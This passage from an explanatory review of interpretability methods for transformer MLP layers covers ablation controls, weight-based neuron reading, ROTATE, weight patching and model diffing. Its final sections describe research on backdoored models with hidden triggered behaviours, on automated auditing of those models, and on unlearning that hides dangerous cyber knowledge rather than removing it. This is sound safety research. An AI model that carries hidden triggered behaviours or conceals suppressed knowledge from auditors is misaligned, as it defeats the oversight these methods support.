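| 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 23 | 1 | 1 |

The study concludes that the choice of the next word depends more directly on MLP layers than on attention. The difference is very large for interventions that start early, but from layer 10 to layer 16, removing attention worsened the token's rank slightly more than removing the MLP layers did.

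Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. Removing the MLP writes in the same middle layers, from layer 12 onward, changed it by 5.03, compared with 0.56 for attention. The original token stayed near the top, but the distribution around it changed drastically. The later MLP layers may normally control how confident the model is, or removing 12 of them may produce a state the remaining layers can't handle.

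Interventions that start later remove fewer layers, so their effects would tend to shrink even if every layer were equally important. Removing a fixed number of neighbouring layers at each depth would correct for this.

A layer's importance can also depend on the token. In another prompt, removing attention outputs from layer 13 onward at every position except the last changed the entropy of the prediction by 0.32 after "recognition" and by 2.12 after "symbolic". The effect at one token, or the average over all tokens, can therefore be a poor guide to the effect at another.

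The paper acknowledges that its interventions may create unusual states and that it didn't compare them with mean ablation. Patching in writes from other ordinary texts would also help, because each write stays realistic, although the combination may still be unusual. Removing only the concept's component causes a much smaller disturbance. If the effect persists in all of these tests, an unusual state is an unlikely explanation. Another check is to compare the stream's length after the intervention with its normal range.

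### Convincing results from random networks

A method can also find a concept in a network that has learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues call such results "dead salmons", after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed pictures of people in social situations to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found apparent brain responses because it tested many points without correcting for the number of tests. Likewise, if a researcher tests 1,000 irrelevant neurons at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will seem to respond to the concept.

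Correcting for multiple tests doesn't always solve the problem, because a random network can also preserve real information about its input. Méloux and colleagues therefore compare a trained network with randomized copies that have the same architecture. They train a new probe on each copy and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that do at least as well}}{1 + \text{number of random networks}}$$

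If 3 out of 100 random networks match the trained one, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get $p$ below 0.05 if none of them matches the trained one.

They first tested probes for positive and negative film reviews in BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer predicted the sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random networks. Beating chance is therefore not enough to show that a layer has learned about sentiment. The vectors were averages over all the tokens in a sentence, and such an average can preserve a lot of information about which words the sentence contains, even in a random network. The test used only 1,000 sentences, so it doesn't rule out that BERT's layers have learned something about sentiment.

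In a similar test on parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. A third test used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time, the random networks kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and the output of the random layers explained about 38%. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings and were clearly better than the random ones by the end of the network. So the model had learned something about geography in its later layers, but most of what the probe could read was already in the embeddings.

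Randomizing the entire network shows what the architecture and the probe can achieve when the network is untrained. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing only the later layers shows what training those layers adds. The closest equivalent for a single MLP write is to randomize that MLP layer alone and train a new probe on its output. Shuffling the concept labels tests whether the probe is flexible enough to fit noise.

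Interventions need such controls too. Méloux and colleagues cite work showing that some causal methods can find a supposed algorithm in a random network, especially if researchers can try many ways of matching the network's activations to the algorithm. A researcher who tries hundreds of directions and reports the one that steers best should run the same search on a randomized network, then test the chosen direction on new prompts.

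## What can be read from the weights without running the model?

Raw-weight analysis needs only the model file. It covers all of a model's neurons at once, including those that almost never activate on the available texts, but it can't show how often a neuron activates or whether its activations are positive or negative.

### Neurons and singular vectors

The oldest method takes the dot product $u_k \cdot w$ of a neuron's output vector $w$ with each token's unembedding row $u_k$, then ranks the tokens by the result. Geva and colleagues did this in 2022. Dar, Geva and colleagues used the vocabulary to interpret the weights of attention heads as well in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2023).

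Neurons aren't the only way to divide up a weight matrix. In a 2022 post, beren and Sid Black argued that the singular vectors of transformer weight matrices are highly interpretable. The singular value decomposition writes an MLP layer's output matrix as

$$W_{\text{out}} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, p_k\, q_k^{\top}$$

Each $p_k$ is a direction in the residual stream, each $q_k$ is the pattern of neuron activations that produces it, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the connection between them. A researcher can look up the top words for $p_k$ instead of for $w$.

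Singular vectors may not correspond to concepts, for two reasons. First, singular vectors have to be at right angles to each other, while superposition forces many concept directions closer together. Second, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, so the model may never produce a pattern $q_k$ that mixes thousands of neurons in fixed proportions.

Kearney's MIT master's thesis, *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models* (2023), compared the two kinds of direction in GPT-2 on 12 linguistic concepts, such as whether a word is a plural noun or whether a token has appeared before. For each concept, Kearney sampled 5,000 tokens with the concept and 5,000 without it, ran the model to record its states, and looked for the single direction from the weights that best separated the two groups.

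The neurons' input weights did best on most concepts. For repeated tokens, the best neuron in layer 1 was 94% accurate on held-out examples, compared with 60% for the best singular vector. A layer has four times as many neurons as singular vectors, which gives more chances for a high score, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The two methods were nearly equal on some concepts, such as whether a token is the third-to-last in a sentence, where the best accuracy at any layer was 66% for neurons and 64% for singular vectors.

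### Matching what neurons write with what they read

Weights can also show which neurons might affect later ones. If one neuron's output vector points the same way as a later neuron's input weights, the first can help activate the second. Kearney calculated the cosine similarity between every output vector and every neuron's input weights in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J.

Kearney found that most layers' output vectors best matched the input weights of the same layer, though Kearney had expected the best matches to be in the next few layers. Many neurons' output vectors matched their own input weights. Some of these neurons, which Kearney called preserve neurons, wrote along the direction they detected. Others, called erasure neurons, wrote in the opposite direction.

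These matches are too strong to be due to chance. GPT-2 Medium has about 98,000 neurons and a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions, so a random vector's best match would have a cosine similarity of about 0.13. Kearney's plots of matches across layers show many output vectors with a similarity of at least 0.4.

The cosine similarity between a neuron's input weights and output vector doesn't show how much the neuron erases. Suppose the stream has strength 3 along a unit vector $r$, and a ReLU neuron has input weights $2r$ and output vector $-0.4r$. Ignoring normalization, its activation is 6, so it writes −2.4 along $r$ and leaves 0.6. If the output vector were $-0.1r$, the cosine similarity would still be −1, but the neuron would remove only 0.6 and leave 2.4.

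Kearney tested a few of these neurons from layer 1 of GPT-2 on the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English text. Adding an erasure neuron's output moved the values along its input direction closer to zero, made them less spread out, and made them much less correlated with the original values. Preserve neurons had the opposite effect. With a preserve neuron in place, the MLP's total write along that neuron's input direction closely followed the incoming strength, and without the neuron this correlation vanished or reversed. This is good evidence that the tested neurons do what their weights suggest, but the sample was small and came from the layer that seemed to have the most such neurons.

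Gerstner and Schütze later compared input and output weights in 12 models with gated neurons. Neurons that strengthen what they detect dominated the early-middle layers, while later layers tended more towards neurons that weaken it. Gerstner and Schütze think the strengthening neurons enrich the representation of a concept, as one of the first steps in recalling facts about it. Kearney's explanation, which the weights alone can't distinguish from theirs, is that these neurons protect a concept from interference by other neurons.

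The order of these two tendencies seems to conflict with the recordings by Scherbakov and colleagues, in which MLP layers opposed concept directions before the middle of the network and supported them afterwards. The results could both be right, because a count based on weights treats rarely active and always active neurons equally, and a layer can strengthen a concept using neurons that detect something else.

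### How ROTATE splits a weight vector

When a neuron promotes several concepts, its top-token list mixes their tokens together. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduced ROTATE, a method that tries to separate the concepts using only the weights.

It relies on kurtosis, which measures how much of the variation in a set of numbers comes from a few extreme values. If $z_k$ is the score of token $k$, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, then

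$$\text{Kurt}(z) = \text{average over } k \text{ of} \left(\frac{z_k - \mu}{s}\right)^4 - 3$$

A normal distribution has an excess kurtosis of 0. If 10 tokens out of 1,000 have a score of 1 and the rest have 0, the kurtosis is about 95. If 500 tokens have a score of 1, the kurtosis is −2. A neuron that strongly promotes a small group of words therefore has high kurtosis.

To test whether high kurtosis indicates a single concept, Avrahamy and colleagues used neurons that earlier work had identified as each representing one concept. The median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. This test is slightly circular, because these neurons were known for having clear patterns in their top tokens. Better evidence comes from OLMo 2, in which the kurtosis of output vectors was near zero before training and rose sharply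 early on, so a random network wouldn't pass a test for high kurtosis.

Kurtosis doesn't measure whether the words are related, though, so ten unrelated words would also give a kurtosis of 95. ROTATE depends on related words having similar unembedding rows, which means a direction that strongly promotes one tends to promote the others.

The method starts from a neuron's weight vector $w$ and looks for a nearby vector $v$ with high kurtosis. It minimizes

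$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda \log\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(z)\big) + 1 - \cos(w, v)$$

where $z$ now contains the token scores of $v$. The first term rewards high kurtosis, the rest penalizes moving away from $w$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. ROTATE gets $v$ by reflecting $w$:

$$v = w - 2\,\frac{w \cdot h}{h \cdot h}\,h$$

For example, $w = (2, 1)$ and $h = (1, -1)$ give $v = (1, 2)$, which has the same length as $w$ and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with it. A single reflection can turn $w$ into any vector of the same length, so by learning $h$ the optimizer searches all directions for a suitable $v$. The map from $w$ to $v$ is strictly a reflection rather than a rotation, but using two reflections, which together make a rotation, worked no better.

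Avrahamy and colleagues call each $v$ a vocabulary channel. Repeating the search from scratch mostly finds the same channel, so ROTATE masks the tokens whose scores in $v$ are furthest from the mean and searches again. It does this 50 times per weight vector. It also masks known "glitch tokens" from the start, because these barely trained tokens can have extreme scores that bias the search toward them.

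One neuron in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a gate vector with channels for "instructions" and "accept", and an output vector with channels for "follow", "orders" and "obedience". The neuron seems to detect instructions and promote words about obeying them.

ROTATE's results are fairly stable across random starts. In runs from four random starts on 50 neurons, matched channels had an average cosine similarity of 0.9. On one H100 graphics card, ROTATE took 3.8 hours to process a whole layer of Gemma-2-2B-it and 6.7 hours for a layer of Llama.

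### Do the channels describe the neuron?

Text is needed to test channels but not to find them. Avrahamy and colleagues recorded activations on 2 million tokens. For each channel, they gave a language model the top 50 tokens and texts that strongly activated the channel. The language model wrote a description, then 40 texts that matched it and 40 that didn't. The faithfulness score is the share of channels for which the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the non-matching ones.

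A second score, completeness, measures how much of a neuron's behaviour the channels cover. For a text that activated the neuron, the researchers took the channel most aligned with the model's state and mixed its description with four from other neurons. A language model then had to pick the correct description, so random guessing would score 0.20.

The comparison method used sparse autoencoder features from the residual stream that were most similar to the neuron's weights. The table gives the range for two ways of describing those features:

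| Model and layer | Faithfulness, ROTATE | Faithfulness, autoencoder | Faithfulness, random | Completeness, ROTATE | Completeness, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.45–0.49 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.40–0.44 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.41–0.46 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.40–0.41 |
| Gemma, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.36–0.42 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.35–0.37 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.42–0.49 |

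ROTATE did better than the autoencoders in every test, although more than half of its channels in Gemma failed the faithfulness test. The comparison somewhat favors ROTATE, because the autoencoders were trained to describe the accumulated stream rather than single neurons. It also used only 15 autoencoder features per neuron, but 50 ROTATE channels.

These scores are all for the gate vector, so they concern what activates a neuron rather than what it writes. To test the output vector, Avrahamy and colleagues inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat words, and counted how often the model produced a channel's words. Removing that channel from the vector before inserting it made those words 87% to 90% less frequent on average. Removing a different channel made them 14% to 24% more frequent. The channels do seem to affect which words the model produces from an output vector, but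 the model doesn't normally use the vector this way. The researchers had to multiply the vectors by several hundred to make them as long as token embeddings.

They also removed channels from the gate vector. The neuron's activation fell almost to zero on texts assigned to the removed channel and hardly changed on other texts. The drop partly follows from how the texts were assigned. If $v$ has length 1 and $x$ is the MLP layer's input, removing $v$ lowers the gate product by $(w \cdot v)(v \cdot x)$, and each text was assigned to the channel with the largest $v \cdot x$. The small change on other texts is more informative, because the method doesn't guarantee it.

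Avrahamy and colleagues also combined the channel descriptions from their method, ROTATE, into descriptions of 150 Llama neurons and compared them with descriptions from two activation-based methods. A language model judged which description better explained a given text, and overall it chose ROTATE's two to three times as often as the alternative. Against the descriptions by Choi and colleagues, ROTATE did best on moderately strong activations, winning 63–69% of comparisons. On the strongest activations, it nearly tied with the other method, which combines activating texts with vocabulary projection.

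The judge may have favoured descriptions that mention more topics. For one neuron, the activation-based description was mainly about sleep, while ROTATE's covered sleep, bursting, suspension, central locations and code that filters arrays. The judge preferred ROTATE's description when the text was C++ code about host names. Asking the judge to predict where a neuron does and doesn't activate would penalize overly broad descriptions.

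### Where do the channel words come from?

In a sample of 20 gate vectors from Gemma, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the neuron's own top 200, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, even though the loss keeps $v$ close to $w$. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as evidence that ROTATE finds words that ordinary projection misses.

But a rank near the middle of the list means that $w$ promotes the word about as much as it promotes a typical one. Splitting $v$ into a part along $w$ and a part $n$ at right angles to it gives

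$$u_k \cdot v = \cos(w, v)\,(u_k \cdot w) + u_k \cdot n$$

If a word doesn't score high in $w$, its high score in $v$ has to come from $n$, the part that the search added. Many channel words may therefore reflect the unembedding more than the neuron. The median could exaggerate the problem, because some channels have their meaningful words at the bottom of the list instead of the top.

The channels' faithfulness is better than random, so they aren't all invented. The activating texts used to write the descriptions don't explain the scores either, because descriptions written the same way from words taken directly from the raw projection had a faithfulness of only 0.10 on 20 Gemma neurons. It would help to know whether the channels that pass the test are the ones whose words rank highly under $w$ itself.

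### Output vectors that barely match any word

A second paper by Oskin gives a much less encouraging picture of raw output vectors. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained six models of the size of GPT-2 small that differ only in how their MLP neurons work. For each neuron, Oskin found the token whose unembedding row, after subtracting the average row, had the highest cosine similarity with the output vector. A random direction also has a best match, so the table shows how far the median neuron exceeded it in four of the models:

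| Activation function | Best match of a random direction | First third of layers | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0.143 | −0.002 | −0.001 | +0.006 |
| Sigmoid | 0.143 | +0.003 | −0.001 | +0.031 |
| Softplus | 0.141 | +0.001 | −0.001 | +0.042 |
| ReLU | 0.141 | +0.002 | −0.002 | +0.022 |

For comparison, the stream just before the final normalization scored 0.249. Typical output vectors match single words no better than chance in the first two thirds of the network, and only slightly better in the last third.

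The output vectors do contain some information about words. In the GELU model, the tokens that a neuron helped predict were on average at the 86th percentile of its ranking, and a third of them were in the top 1%. Some of this is guaranteed, because Oskin credits a neuron with a token when the neuron's activation times the token's score is large. Still, the output vector only narrows the choice to about a seventh of the vocabulary. Activations accounted for 52% of the variation in how much neurons contributed, and they can't be computed from the weights alone.

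### Why do the two papers seem to disagree?

Much of the difference comes from how the two methods measure a match. Oskin compared an unmodified output vector with one word at a time, whereas ROTATE changes the vector until it strongly promotes a few words. Suppose an output vector has a cosine similarity of 0.10 with each of 20 words about sleep. Oskin's test would miss this pattern, because even a random direction has a similarity of 0.143 with its best match. A person reading the vector's top words would notice it, because a random direction's top words are usually unrelated. Oskin also reports the median neuron, which could be at chance even if a minority of neurons match words very well.

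The papers agree more closely about unmodified weights. Oskin projected neurons' input weights in the GELU model and recovered 7% of the eight tokens that activated each neuron most, compared with 1.6% for guessing. Avrahamy and colleagues found that raw projection of gate vectors did worse than chance in Gemma, a much larger model with far more training, so the weakness of raw projection isn't limited to small models. Both tests used input-side weights. The ROTATE paper has no equivalent test of raw output vectors, and its faithfulness scores can't be used to dispute Oskin's results for them.

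Depth also matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. ROTATE's best result was at layer 18 of Llama's 32, in the middle third, where Oskin found nothing above chance. In a wider test, faithfulness was 0.47 even at layer 2 of Gemma. Using the same matrix for the embedding and unembedding could make early layers easier to read with the unembedding, but both Gemma and Oskin's models do this.

Size and training are harder to rule out. Llama has about 12 times as many neurons as Oskin's models, so more of them could specialize in a few words. Oskin's GELU model trained on about 9 billion tokens, which may be too few for the structure to develop fully, whereas the OLMo 2 measurements extended over 4 trillion. But an earlier study found neurons with high vocabulary kurtosis in GPT-2 models, mostly in middle and late layers, so small models can have at least some of them.

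The excess also depends on the activation function. In the last third of layers in Oskin's models, it was seven times as large with softplus as with GELU, although the models had the same size and training data. Gemma and Llama use gated neurons, which the table does not cover.

No published experiment separates these explanations. Running ROTATE on Oskin's models and Oskin's test on Llama's output vectors, layer by layer, could help separate them. For now, the measure and the choice of weight vector explain the most. There is also little reason yet to trust the top words of a typical raw output vector before the last third of a network.

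### Letting the model's activations guide the reading

Oskin's results for input weights improved greatly after a change that requires running the model. For each layer and each of the 512 most common tokens, Oskin placed the token at a fixed position in several texts and averaged the resulting inputs to the MLP layer. These averages, which show how the layer itself represents each token, replace the unembedding's rows in the dot product.

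With this table, Oskin could identify from the weights 58.9% of the eight tokens that most activated a neuron, after correction for chance, compared with 7% using the unembedding. The neurons were the same, so the weights already contained this information, but in coordinates that the unembedding can't be used to read. The method works only for the strongest tokens, and for the top 256 it did worse than guessing. This is partly because the GELU function doesn't preserve order among negative inputs. An input of −0.75 gives about −0.17, while an input of −3 gives almost zero.

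Parameter decomposition uses activations for a different purpose, which is to choose how to divide a weight matrix. It writes the matrix as a sum of simple components, each of which reads one direction and writes another. Neurons provide one such division, but there are infinitely many. The two-dimensional identity matrix, for instance, can be written in two ways:

$$I = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

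The matrix alone gives no reason to prefer either version. But if every input is a multiple of (1, 0) or (0, 1), there is a reason to prefer the first version, because it needs only one component at a time while the second always needs both.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, apply this idea to language models with a method called ASPD. Its output for an input $x$ is

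$$\hat{y} = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$$

Component $c$ reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. The gate $g_c$ is 1 if a matching feature of the residual stream is active and 0 otherwise. ASPD learns the features and components together. One term in its loss trains the features to reconstruct the model's activations, and another trains the components to reproduce the weight matrix's output. In the main experiments, ASPD learned from 2 billion tokens and used an average of 32 components per token.

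Cao and colleagues tested interpretability by asking a language model to pick the odd one out of five texts, four that activated one component and one that activated a different component. Random guessing scores 0.20. For an MLP output matrix in Gemma-2-2B, ASPD scored 0.62, a transcoder 0.29, and VPD, an earlier decomposition method, 0.20. ASPD's components were therefore much easier to interpret, but they weren't clearly better for making precise edits. When the researchers removed components to change one chosen feature, ASPD's edits were 2.7 times as specific as random ones and the transcoder's were 4.3 times as specific, with large uncertainty for both. ASPD's edits were clearly more specific on the larger Qwen-3-8B, but that test used an attention matrix.

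The method also improves on matching directions by cosine similarity, since two neurons can match perfectly and never be active on the same text. Cao and colleagues score the connection between two components as

$$\text{average of}\,\big[g_2\, g_1 (v_1 \cdot x)\big] \times (u_1 \cdot v_2)$$

The first factor comes from running the model and is zero if the two components are never active together. The second measures how well the first component's writing direction matches the second component's reading direction, much as in Kearney's analysis. In the MLP layer of GPT-2's block 7, this method linked a component for news organizations such as NBC and Fox to one for news in general, which writes to later features for news, papers and tabloids.

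ASPD is less of a weight analysis than its name suggests, and Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their framework. ASPD's loss requires the components only to reproduce the original matrix's output on the training texts, not to add up to the matrix. On unusual text, the components could therefore describe a computation that the matrix doesn't perform, and one would have to compare their output with the matrix's on such text before relying on them.

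## When do activations, weights or both give the better answer?

An MLP write is $\sum_i a_i w_i$. The output vectors $w_i$ come from the weights and limit what a layer could write, while the activations $a_i$ determine what it did write on a given input. In the two-neuron example, activations of 1.5 and 0.5 made the layer add 2.5 along the concept direction (0, 1, 0). On another input, the activations might be 0 and 2. The write is then

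$$0 \cdot (0, 2, 0) + 2 \cdot (0, -1, 1) = (0, -2, 2)$$

and its strength along the concept direction is −2. The layer now weakens the concept that it strengthened before, although no weight has changed.

The weights can still show what a layer is unable to write. Both output vectors have a zero in the first coordinate, so this layer can't write along (1, 0, 0) on any input. A recording could only show that it didn't do so on the inputs recorded. Real MLP layers can rarely be ruled out in this way, because they have several times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and their output vectors can usually combine to reach any direction.

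### How the two kinds of evidence compare

| | Weights alone | Recorded activations |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on a dataset | None for producing a reading, but testing it takes texts | The reading can change with the texts |
| Rare or dormant concepts | Present in the weights, but hard to recognize | Missed unless a text triggers them |
| Interaction between layers | Which neurons could affect each other | Which neurons were active together |
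| Strength and sign | Only per unit of activation | Measured on each input |
| Compute cost | From one matrix multiplication to hours per layer | Grows with the amount of text |
| Access needed | The model file | A running model with hooks |

Recorded activations cover only the texts that someone chose to run. Researchers call a sparse autoencoder feature "dead" if it never activates on their dataset. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) found that up to 29% of the features in some Gemma 2 autoencoders were dead. For each of 1,850 dead features, they looked up the words it promotes and used them to build 150 sentences and 1,450 random word combinations. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features in residual stream autoencoders, but only 9.1% of those in MLP autoencoders. In 73% of the successes, the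 prompt was only a start token and one word. Ordinary text rarely looks like that, so some of the features that activated may still not matter in practice.

Backdoors are a harder case, because the behaviour appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) tested whether steering could switch off backdoors in 16 models. A direction built from six general questions worked no better than random directions. One built from the trigger worked better, but someone checking an unfamiliar model wouldn't know the trigger. The weights contain the backdoor whether or not the trigger appears, but it is difficult to find among hundreds of thousands of neurons without an earlier version of the model to compare with.

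On interaction between layers, matching weights and joint activity both only suggest that one neuron affects another. Confirming it takes an intervention.

Recorded activations have the clearest advantage over weights in showing how strongly a neuron activates and with which sign. For example, the weights alone don't show that the "John" neuron studied by Shone and Dunlap writes its word through negative activations.

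Analyzing weights can take longer than recording activations. Ranking the vocabulary for one neuron takes a single matrix multiplication, but ROTATE needs several hours per layer. Recording activations for a few hundred prompts is quick by comparison. It becomes slow only when researchers search a huge collection of texts for the ones that activate each neuron most.

Access rarely determines whether researchers use weights or activations, since anyone with the model file can usually run the model too. But researchers whose hardware can't run a large model can still read its weights one layer at a time, and some remote services record activations for people who don't have the weights.

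### Describing what activates a neuron and what it does

Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates on sentences about business and competition and promotes words about war. Describing only what activates it or only what it promotes would be misleading. Together, the two descriptions suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

The researchers compared three ways of describing neurons and features. In each, a language model writes the description from different evidence:

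- Activating texts: the passages that activate the neuron most strongly.
- Vocabulary projection: the highest- and lowest-scoring words for the neuron's output vector.
- Token change: the words whose logits change most when researchers set the neuron's activation to a high value on 32 short random texts.

They tested the descriptions in two ways. For the input test, another language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the neuron's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers amplified the neuron while the model continued openings such as "I think". They did the same with two other neurons, and a judge model had to pick the set of continuations that fitted the description. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

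For 2,560 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, descriptions based on activating texts passed the input test 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for vocabulary projection and 74.0% for token change. The order reversed on the output test. For features of Gemma 2's residual stream, activating texts scored 49.2%, vocabulary projection 56.5% and token change 54.9%. Combining the methods usually worked best on both tests, and for Gemma 2 it beat the best single method by 6 to 10 percentage points.

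The 71.2% is less impressive than it sounds because even an unrelated description of a neuron would pass about half the time, since one of the two average activations nearly always has to be higher. The output descriptions also worked worse for MLP layers, where the best methods reached 45–50%, than for the residual stream, where they reached about 66%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers are harder to steer because each one changes the stream only a little. They also didn't distinguish between the concepts a feature promotes and those it suppresses, which is a serious gap for gated neurons.

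In a manual comparison of 100 features, the descriptions from activating texts and from vocabulary projection were similar for 41. For 23 they were complementary, as in the "trade war" example, and for another 23 the projection gave a broader version of the same concept. For the remaining 13, the two descriptions had no clear connection. The comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so disagreements are probably more common among features in general.

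### Moving weights between models

Activation patching can show that a component carries a behaviour, but the component may only be passing on something that an earlier one produced. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to answer in capital letters by changing a single early neuron, A. On the instruction "use capitals", A now writes a strength of 1 along some direction, where it used to write 0. A later neuron, B, is identical in both models and has an activation of three times the strength it receives along that direction. The table shows what happens when a researcher copies parts of the fine-tuned model into the base model:

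| Copied into the base model | B's activation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| A's activation | 3 |
| B's activation | 3 |
| A's weights | 3 |
| B's weights | 0 |

Copying activations gives the same result for both neurons. Copying weights singles out A, the one that fine-tuning changed.

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this idea to study how models learn to follow instructions. They worked mainly with base and instruction-tuned versions of three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. For each neuron, they copied its gate, input and output vectors from the tuned model into the base model and ran the same prompt. They did the same with part of each attention head's weights.

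To measure the effect, they first computed an instruction direction, the difference of means between the tuned model's streams on the same prompts with and without an instruction. They took this direction from the layer where adding it to the base model's stream best restored the behaviour. If $F$ is the similarity between a model's stream at that layer and the instruction direction, the score of a neuron or head is

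$$\frac{F(\text{patched base}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})}$$

A score of 0.2 means that copying one neuron closes a fifth of the gap between the two models. The method worked for six kinds of instruction, including writing in capitals and avoiding commas. For the other instructions in the benchmark, the directions were too weak to use.

On the capitals task, activation patching mostly pointed to attention heads in the middle layers and neurons near them, while weight patching pointed to neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring them alone recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues also traced which neurons supply the 20 most important heads. These neurons overlapped with those found by weight patching by 51% on average for the capitals task and 35% across all six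 tasks in the smallest model. They conclude that early neurons supply the information about the instruction, middle heads gather it, and later neurons turn it into words.

Some of this order may come from the method. An early neuron receives nearly the same input in both models, so its new weights can work immediately in the base model. A later neuron may have learned to respond to signals from other fine-tuned layers, which the base model lacks, so it would get a low score even if its new weights are important. Copying base weights into the tuned model, one neuron at a time, would be a good check because the other fine-tuned layers would stay in place. Testing single neurons can also miss effects that depend on a group. Sun and colleagues found that the early neurons work collectively and that the behaviour collapses suddenly once enough of them are removed.

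Copying only the gate vectors or only the input vectors identified many of the same neurons as copying the gate, input and output vectors together. Copying only the output vectors did much worse. Fine-tuning seems to have changed when these neurons are active more than it changed what they write, so a researcher who compared only output vectors could miss most of the change.

On three graphics cards, testing every neuron took about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for the 13-billion-parameter one. A gradient-based estimate took 6 seconds for the smaller model and 28 seconds for the larger. It found 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in the smaller model but only 49% in the larger one, so it is better for making a shortlist than for replacing the full test.

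Sun and colleagues used the scores to merge models specialized in code, mathematics and following instructions. Their method had the best average result for three of the four combinations, which is indirect evidence that the scores identify the right neurons. The merged code-and-instruction model scored 54.0 on following instructions, while the two models it combined scored 35.5 and 23.6, so merging must have done more than preserve their existing abilities.

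### Comparing fine-tuned models with their base versions

Many people download models that someone else has modified, and the original is often public, so they can compare the two models' activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this comparison can reveal what a model was trained on if the topic was narrow, because such training strongly biases the activations. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed this bias, so the method may work less well for models with more varied training.

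Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare activations and weights neuron by neuron. They choose neurons using the texts that activate each one, an automated description, and a J-lens reading of its output vector. The chosen neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Their output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. The approach required no labelled examples or further training because the neurons are already part of the model.

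They also tested whether neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, gives the details. There were 68 fine-tuned models, of which 58 had a hidden behaviour and 10 were clean. Claude Opus 5.5 acted as the auditor and examined each model with a hidden behaviour three times with each of three sets of tools:

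| Evidence available to the auditor | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| All of the above, and neuron readings | 75% |

One model talked about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. In cases like this, an auditor can find a dormant concept by comparing two models, without knowing what triggers it.

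The 14-point gain over steering is a better measure of what the neurons add than the 35-point gain over outputs alone. The percentages cover only the 58 models with hidden behaviours, so they leave out false alarms on the clean models. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the audits, using descriptions of how each model was trained, so having people check a sample would be worthwhile.

Shone and Dunlap think the readings work because fine-tuning reuses neurons that already had a function. Their explanation fits Sun and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning changes what neurons write less than it changes when they are active. If fine-tuning gave neurons entirely new functions, descriptions made for the base model would be much less useful.

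### Does unlearning remove knowledge or hide it?

Unlearning methods are supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Shone and Dunlap tested 23 public models after unlearning, using 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. According to 凤凰网, some models scored close to 25%, the rate expected from guessing, when they had to answer with a letter from A to D. But when the researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first for most of the questions they could answer before unlearning.

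The methods seem to hide knowledge in two main ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity acts like a backdoor trigger and disrupts the model's processing. The models that looked most successful on the letter test worked this way. With four other methods (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR), the right answer seems to form partway through the network, and later layers suppress it. Neurons that were already active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times as active, or hundreds of times as active with TAR.

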